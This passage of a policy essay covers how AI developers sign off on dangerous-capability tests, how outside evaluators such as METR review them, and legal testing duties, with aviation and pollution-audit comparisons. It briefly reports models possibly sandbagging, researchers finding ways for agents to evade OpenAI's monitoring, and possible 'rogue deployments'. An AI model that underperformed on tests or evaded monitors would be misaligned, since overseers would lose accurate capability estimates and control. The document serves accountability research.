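Outsiders need a way to check that the developer wrote the plan before it had the scores. The developer could deposit a dated copy with an outside body. To keep the plan private until launch, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that will not match the file if anyone changes the text.

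The developer can still write a weaker plan for the next model or grant itself an exception. The rule is much more effective if someone can refuse to accept a report that breaks it.

### Who signs off at OpenAI

OpenAI staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and submit it, along with any observations that affect how to read the scores, to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper tests. It then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

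Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. A member who recommends delaying a launch therefore needs the executives responsible for that launch to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

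Members of an advisory group may speak more freely because their advice doesn't automatically cancel a launch, and a chief executive who overrules them can't blame a committee. OpenAI also documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. There should therefore be an internal record when a recommendation is overruled. But the framework has no provision for recording an individual member's dissent, and the chair makes the final decision for the group, so the chief executive could receive a recommendation without learning that the group split four to three.

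The group can ask for more elicitation, since the framework's list of deeper tests includes anything else the group requests. But the group sees a compiled report, and whoever compiles it decides which observations are noteworthy. If the Larch team doesn't mention that the model came within one step of solving six of the exercises it failed, the reviewers have no particular reason to ask for another week of elicitation.

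It also matters who runs the tests that the group reviews. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, senior staff in other teams took over responsibility for biology and hacking, and the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has strong research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

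The two accounts disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about the arrangement. Specialists may well test better when they work alongside researchers in their field. But a tester inside a research group may share its deadlines, and fewer people are in a position to notice that the hacking tests got five weeks and the biology tests got one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies more on a single named person. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave release decisions jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the policy works. Before releasing a model that had needed a full assessment, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the capability report, and the feedback they had received from inside and outside the company. The Trust's members have no financial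 stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

The officer has more power than an adviser, because the decision needs the officer's agreement. But Anthropic has given the post to co-founders. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish. Co-founders are hard to intimidate, which helps, but they also hold large stakes in the company, and a positive finding would delay a launch.

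| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Leadership, for one-year terms | Not stated; the officer is an employee |
| Who can overrule them? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Nobody below the board, since the chief executive and officer decide together |
| Can they order more elicitation? | They can ask for deeper tests, but leadership controls the resources | The officer can withhold approval until satisfied |
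| Do they see raw results? | They receive a compiled report | They receive a compiled report and reviewers' feedback |
| Is dissent recorded? | OpenAI records the group's reasoning, with no rule for individual dissent | Critical feedback goes to the board and the Trust |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework answers none of these questions. It names several internal councils that may review and approve the plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, including one for the safety of highly capable AI and one for compliance across Google. Because Google is so large, some of these reviewers may be far removed from the launch, which could make them more independent than anyone at a smaller company. However, the review begins with an alert, so if weak elicitation keeps the score below the alert level, the councils may have nothing to approve. OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point,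 because its advisory group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model, whatever the score.

### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described two reviews, one before staff use and another before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

The step to staff use is more interesting because the model then leaves its isolated research environment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI must first test whether the model tries to get around restrictions, replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and check how easily staff can monitor it. It must also install the same filters against hacking and biological misuse that the public version has. Before release, it must run further safety evaluations, bring in outside testers for its most capable models, and review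 the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use.

An earlier review is valuable because the company has less at stake in the outcome. When employees started using Larch on May 1, OpenAI did not yet have a month of marketing that depended on the result. But the review before staff use seems to focus on how the model behaves, and OpenAI has not said that it requires a minimum amount of elicitation at either step. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions, so it does not have to check every one. A developer could also postpone the review by formally keeping a model in research while more and more staff use it there, although at OpenAI the model's isolation would make it inconvenient for everyday work.

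### Disputed approvals

The best-known dispute about whether an OpenAI model needed sign-off concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which the company launched in November 2023, before the Safety Advisory Group existed. A joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft approved releases at the time. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an account by Keach Hagey, adapted from a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

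Hagey also reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. In another case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and the directors learned of it from an employee.

OpenAI has generally responded to criticism from its former directors by pointing to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security. That finding is relevant to why they dismissed him, but it doesn't establish what he told Murati. A misunderstanding between busy executives is possible, and Hagey's account relies on people who were in the middle of a bitter dispute. There is also no sign that GPT-4 Turbo was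 dangerous or that its tests were wrong.

Even on the most charitable reading, two senior executives held different beliefs about whether a launch needed approval, and they resolved the question because one of them thought to ask. A developer can make this much less likely by having the release system block a model's publication until the reviewers have entered their approval. Toner's case suggests that boards should similarly ask for the approval itself, not for an assurance that it exists.

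### The Boeing comparison

Aviation has much longer experience with employees who approve their own company's products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing staff do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

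In November 2016, during certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives later published the results. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The results show that pressure can be common among people with a formal duty to a regulator, and that many of them would hesitate to report it. However, the survey covered only the perceptions of people who chose to answer, and it didn't measure how many approvals were wrong.

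Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. In early 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in setting salaries and ranking staff for furloughs.

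Boeing's situation differs from that of AI companies in ways that mostly make Boeing look better. Boeing's employees worked on behalf of a regulator that could refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advise the company that appoints them. Aircraft engineers also have established standards for how often a part may fail. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Boeing also had stronger commercial reasons for care, because a crash is visible within minutes and harms the manufacturer's own customers.

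AI companies have one advantage here, because experienced AI researchers can usually find another job within weeks, while a certification engineer with 20 years at Boeing often can't. The researchers may still stay quiet to protect their shares or their friendships.

The remaining problem the panel identified is the easiest for an AI company to address. A developer could bar anyone with a launch target from deciding its reviewers' pay, bonuses and promotions. It could also run Boeing's survey, asking its testers each year whether they have felt pressure to finish early or soften a result, and publish the percentages.

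### What internal teams do well

None of this justifies taking testing away from the developer's staff. They can fine-tune the model, read every transcript and rerun a test the same day, and they know which techniques worked on the last model. OpenAI's staff needed only a few days of evaluation to decide that they could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and an outside team would have needed at least that long to arrange access.

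Those advantages apply much more to running the tests than to judging when the team has done enough. Comparing a training curve with a half-page plan takes skill, but it doesn't take daily access to the model, and speed matters less. This is also the judgement that release pressure distorts most easily. So it makes sense to leave the elicitation with the staff and have people who don't depend on the managers waiting for the launch, such as outside reviewers, decide whether it was enough.

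At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group instead of leadership, and any two members of the group could have the right to order another two weeks of fine-tuning. Leadership could still overrule them, but would have to give the committee its reasons in writing.

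## Bringing in independent evaluators

Outside reviewers aren't waiting for a launch, so they are well placed to judge whether the Larch team tested enough. But a developer that mentions "independent evaluation" may mean that outsiders ran their own tests on the model, read and commented on the developer's evidence, or examined the whole process from inside the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these kinds of work separately, and they need very different access.

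### Running their own tests

When an evaluator runs its own tests, the results depend on what access it has to the model. Through the public service, it can write better prompts and build scaffolding, but refusals and filters will lower the model's scores. A helpful-only version largely removes that problem. If the evaluator can also read the model's written reasoning, it can more easily tell real failures from spurious ones. Fine-tuning access requires the most from the developer, which must either share the weights or run a training service for the evaluator.

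Developers have rarely let outside evaluators fine-tune their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 states that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, could not fine-tune the model. The tests that SecureBio ran on GPT-5.5 and Astra in 2026 removed filters or safeguards, which is different from fine-tuning. The reviewers of gpt-oss came closer, because they could tell OpenAI's staff what to train the model on, and the staff often did so.

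OpenAI's latest agreement with METR gives more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and carry out "elicitation experiments". The quoted terms don't mention fine-tuning. They also concern misaligned behaviour, so an evaluator with the same access to Larch would not be testing whether it can break into a network.

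Outside evaluators with limited access can show that a developer's score was too low, but they can do little to confirm it. Suppose an outside group gets Larch for a week and solves 15 of the 40 exercises with prompts and scaffolding alone. The developer's score of 9 was then clearly a poor measurement. If the group solves 8, readers learn little, because it had less access than the developer's own team and probably less time. The developer would be claiming too much if it cited that result as independent confirmation.

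In the stopping model, three more weeks of testing by an equally productive outside team with the same access as the developer would cut the chance of a missed danger from 0.098 to 0.034. The reduction would be larger if the outsiders brought new methods and smaller if they repeated what the developer had already tried.

Most published testing is still internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them. The other 166 or so came from a small set of outside groups that recur across developers.

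OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks outside assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools, their elicitation methods and their resources. A reader could then tell whether a score came from a serious attempt or a brief one.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

A reviewer can work without access to the model if it has the unredacted report, the results behind it and somebody at the company who will answer questions. For Larch, it would want the training curve, the transcripts of the 31 failures and the reason the team stopped. It can't discover an ability that nobody has elicited, but it can say that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. It has little need for permission to fine-tune the model, though it can recommend fine-tuning.

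METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. In early 2026, it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, using an unredacted version and other material (METR, 2026). It published one review of the February 11 text and another of a revised text from March, with an appendix on the differences.

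Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May METR accepted that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about staff's use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic also overlooked the danger from a model that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

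METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. If this was the survey of 16 researchers that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6, the mistake barely changes the result. Sixteen answers of "no" from a random sample are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 17% of the whole staff thinking "yes", and fifteen with up to 18%. The mistake favoured the company's conclusion, but a random mistake would have done so about half the time, so it is very weak evidence of bias.

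METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of what had emerged since the release, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would "likely disagree" based on the report's evidence alone. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judges that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anyone who had needed to approve the model in February would have had only the report's evidence.

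In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

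This reasoning makes the capability tests even more important. If a model is considered safe mainly because it can't do much damage, the case for its safety is only as good as the elicitation used to measure its abilities.

METR had far more access for its next review, which also covered automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For Larch, a result that doesn't rule out the threshold counts as a positive finding, and METR's opinion comes close to that. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

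### Auditing the whole process

An auditor examines the decisions around the tests as well as the results. At Larch's developer, the auditor would compare the team's written plan with the computing records, ask the engineers why training stopped on May 15, and read what managers wrote to each other on the day a rival launched. The auditor would need internal documents, private interviews and the freedom to follow up anything odd. Being able to fine-tune the model would also help, because the auditor could finish a training run that the team had dropped.

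METR tried a version of this between February 16 and March 16, 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR doesn't mention fine-tuning in its summary of this access. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

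Closer inspection can reveal things that a company's finished documents leave out. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described how one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

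Both leading companies have since let evaluators work inside them. In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. From October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

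Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which is closer to a review of evidence than to an audit. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

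Critics said this fell well short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

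OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agreed that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

Approval lists are a particular problem for an audit of release pressure. The person most likely to know that the Larch team stopped early because of the launch is a junior engineer, who may not want the company to know that they spoke to an assessor. Full access to OpenAI's staff would not be enough, because the first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none of the four groups is currently assigned to check whether OpenAI fine-tuned hard enough on hacking or biology.

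### Control over publication

Outsiders can only use the findings that an evaluator is allowed to publish. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers what terms had applied to publishing evaluators' findings. The options ranged from the evaluator publishing without the company's approval, to the evaluator publishing after review and redaction, to the company reviewing the report and publishing it itself.

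METR has worked under several of these terms within a single year. Anthropic could veto the October misalignment review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says the only changes were minor rewording, some clarifications and a change to one point of method. Under the arrangement that began on October 15, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic can still redact evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, a sensible concern in a report on how AI speeds up research. METR could describe most of the gaps, and it published a table of the evidence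 it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust, especially because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR has been unusually frank about how such terms affect its work. It wrote that the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report* "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note.

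METR also admitted to holding back for the sake of working relationships. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Many careful writers would cut such claims anyway, but METR's discretion favoured the companies, much as the Larch team's small decisions did.

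The pilot was still an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. The four companies had no right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report*. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR stands by the report's conclusions.

OpenAI set out its preferred terms for independent assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas of work and seven principles. OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up and whether its teams followed the conditions in those cases. It also wants them to test safeguards with partial inside access and to see how agents behave around access controls. Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish and may request redactions.

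Computer security researchers usually give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, because early publication would help attackers. A delay makes less sense when an evaluator finds that a team stopped fine-tuning too soon. By the time the Larch team fixes that, the model may have been on sale for two months, and the published report may describe a problem that no longer exists. A reasonable rule would let developers delay publication of anything an attacker could use, but not criticism of the testing itself.

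The principles would also give assessors more specific claims to test. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants each safety claim to state which risks and circumstances it covers, what it assumes and where it stops holding. The Larch team would then have to write something like "Larch can't carry out a full network attack for a customer who has no access to the weights and spends less than $1m", rather than simply report that the model "lacks the ability".

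Apollo's terms at OpenAI protect it more than METR's did in the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

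Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and work out which evaluators are competent. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will be able to tell. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff will always leave gaps, and notes that even METR's Hugging Face report did not include its prompts or code.

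### Money, staff and friendships

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every conflict, because METR can't do its most valuable work unless the companies give it access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." Its reasons include that METR has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke.

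Gyges also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic socially, and cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI labs. Under the stricter rules for accountants, one who had lived with or dated people at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

Independent evaluators can have personal and professional ties to the developers whose models they test. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies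 and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading labs are well suited to evaluating models.

They have a point, since somebody who has never trained a large model would have trouble judging whether Larch's fine-tuning was any good. Recusal is a less drastic remedy than barring such people. A former Anthropic researcher could spend the first two years at METR working only on other companies' models. The marriage is harder to handle because it is ongoing, but METR could keep the investigator off OpenAI's cases. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include sections on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods.

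Some outside evaluators take money from the companies whose models they test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluations reported in their own system cards, and that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for most of the rest. Evaluators who depend on a few donors may come to share the donors' opinions about which dangers matter.

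Evaluators can also be biased towards alarming results. Leicht argues that dramatic findings about a new model's capabilities appeal to the media, founders and social media users, which pushes evaluators to focus on them. This partly helps elicitation, because a group that gains attention by finding danger will look harder for it than a developer that would have to delay a launch. It becomes a problem when a result is ambiguous and each side interprets it in its own favour. If the developer scores Larch at 9 and an outside group scores it at 21, the two should exchange transcripts and publish them, so that readers can see which exercises account for the difference.

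### Assurance levels and payment

In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed a way of describing how much a given audit can show. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as the baseline for all leading developers |
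| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Recommended soon for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

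Labels like these would keep a light review from being mistaken for a deep one. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section, based on a single document, would rank near the bottom. METR's embedded work at Anthropic is presumably closer to AAL-2. The levels describe access and trust more than elicitation, though, so an AAL-1 audit of Larch might confirm that the developer ran the tests it described without establishing that the tests were good. Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem by insisting that auditors set their own metrics and criteria rather than just validate the company's choices.

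They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing in either direction. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They would have a nonprofit body oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. Several of the listed contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, though much less from being audited themselves.

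Leicht proposes separating the technical work of evaluation from the politics. Evaluators would become ordinary commercial firms, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Insurers could also hire them. A company that had insured Larch's developer against damage from a hacking spree would lose money if the 9 was wrong, so it would want a thorough evaluator.

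### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already limited how many years in a row an auditor could visit the same factory.

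The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system. They assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the researchers checked readings there too.

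Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

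Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly only at the factories in the new system. Choosing more honest people therefore can't explain the result. Similarly, the terms on which METR's staff work probably matter more than whether they are the kind of people who would stand up to Anthropic, though much of the argument about METR concerns their character.

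The Gujarat trial's numbers won't carry over to AI. The auditors there were recording false measurements, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, so a reform would have less to correct. The trial also changed several things at once, and its results don't cleanly separate the effect of the pool from that of the repeat measurements. METR says it already takes no money from developers, and changing who pays would do little for such an evaluator. METR does depend on developers for access, which a legal requirement gave Gujarat's auditors.

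A chimney also has a true level of emissions that a second technician can measure, but nobody can measure the best score Larch could reach, so a second team can only try harder and report a higher lower bound. Repeat testing would still expose evaluators who had barely tried. Suppose a pool paid for a second, well-funded attempt at one audited model in five, and that such an attempt caught a lazy evaluation 60% of the time. Each lazy evaluation would then have a 12% chance of being caught, and an evaluator that did ten would have a 72% chance of being caught at least once.

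Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors, while AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps as few qualified evaluators. Choosing at random among five evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest, but many of the people involved would already know each other.

Honest audit reports lowered pollution because the regulator read them and could fine or close the factories.

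### What happens after a finding

AI companies face less of that pressure, and there is little public evidence of what they do with outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers, led by Stephen Casper, classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that pointed to what could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

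Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

A company can act on a finding without meeting that demanding definition. It might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or describe a new safeguard in a system card without naming the group that prompted it. It might already have fixed the problem after the evaluator reported it privately. OpenAI says that testing by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, but that statement is too general to match to individual findings. Suppose companies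 acted on 60% of the significant findings but publicly credited the evaluator in only a quarter of those cases. The researchers would then have found a documented response to 15% of the significant findings, close to the 14% they did find.

The figure would be 14% whether companies ignored the other findings or acted on them without documenting it. Nobody outside the companies can tell which happened, and that is a fair criticism of the companies even if they did act. A documented response may also be weak, so the 25 findings that received one were not necessarily resolved.

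Governments responded to the findings only slightly more often. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211, and binding action in one case. They recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up like those in the food, drug and finance industries.

A developer could adopt the simplest part of this on its own by replying publicly to each outside finding within, say, 60 days and stating whether it has fixed the problem, disputes it or accepts the risk. OpenAI did roughly this for gpt-oss when it reported which of the 22 recommendations it had followed. If outside evaluators gave Larch a score of 21, its developer would then have to either apply the safeguards for the hacking threshold or explain why 21 doesn't count.

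## Using legal duties to change the developer's calculation

Replying publicly to an outside score is a small burden for Larch's developer. A law can impose much larger burdens, but whether they lead to more testing depends on where they enter the stopping model.

In the starting case, the developer tested for two weeks and the chance of an undetected danger was 0.098. Suppose a law adds an expected $60m to the cost of releasing Larch without noticing the danger. *B* rises from $250m to $310m, the team tests for three weeks, and the chance of an undetected danger falls to 0.069. If the law instead adds the $60m to the cost of a positive finding, by requiring expensive safeguards or a delay, *C* rises from $100m to $160m. The team then tests for only one week, and the chance rises to 0.14. A law that required four weeks of equally productive testing would lower the chance to 0.048.

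### The EU's standard for testing

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. It does not list Meta. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they meet the Act. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee it.

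The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text online, including the appendix on testing. Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The appendix's examples of how to do this are fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools like those its customers will have.

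The text doesn't settle whether testers must fine-tune closed models. A developer could use the reasoning in OpenAI's April 2025 framework to argue that testers need not fine-tune a model that criminals can't retrain. A regulator could answer that the duty to minimise under-elicitation requires more than matching what criminals can do, particularly if the model might be sandbagging. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the appendix.

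Under the appendix, testing teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations, and "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods. The single week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o would have fallen well short. Teams must also get adequate computing power, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

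Larch's developer could claim to have met the 20-day figure without changing its schedule. Its team started testing an early version on May 4 and managers signed off on May 29, a span of 20 weekdays. The team had the final checkpoint for only the last week, but the appendix doesn't specify which checkpoint the 20 days apply to. The figure is also only an example, so a developer could argue that fewer days are enough for a familiar automated test.

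The Code is clearly better than OpenAI's own framework in one respect. Under OpenAI's framework, a low automated score can end the process, whereas the Code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, whatever the early scores. They can reuse parts of earlier assessments of that model that are still appropriate.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed.

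To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This gives the developer a reason to want low scores on the tests that take the least effort. The benchmarks must also be state of the art, which limits this problem if someone checks that they are.

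### What the regulator gets to read

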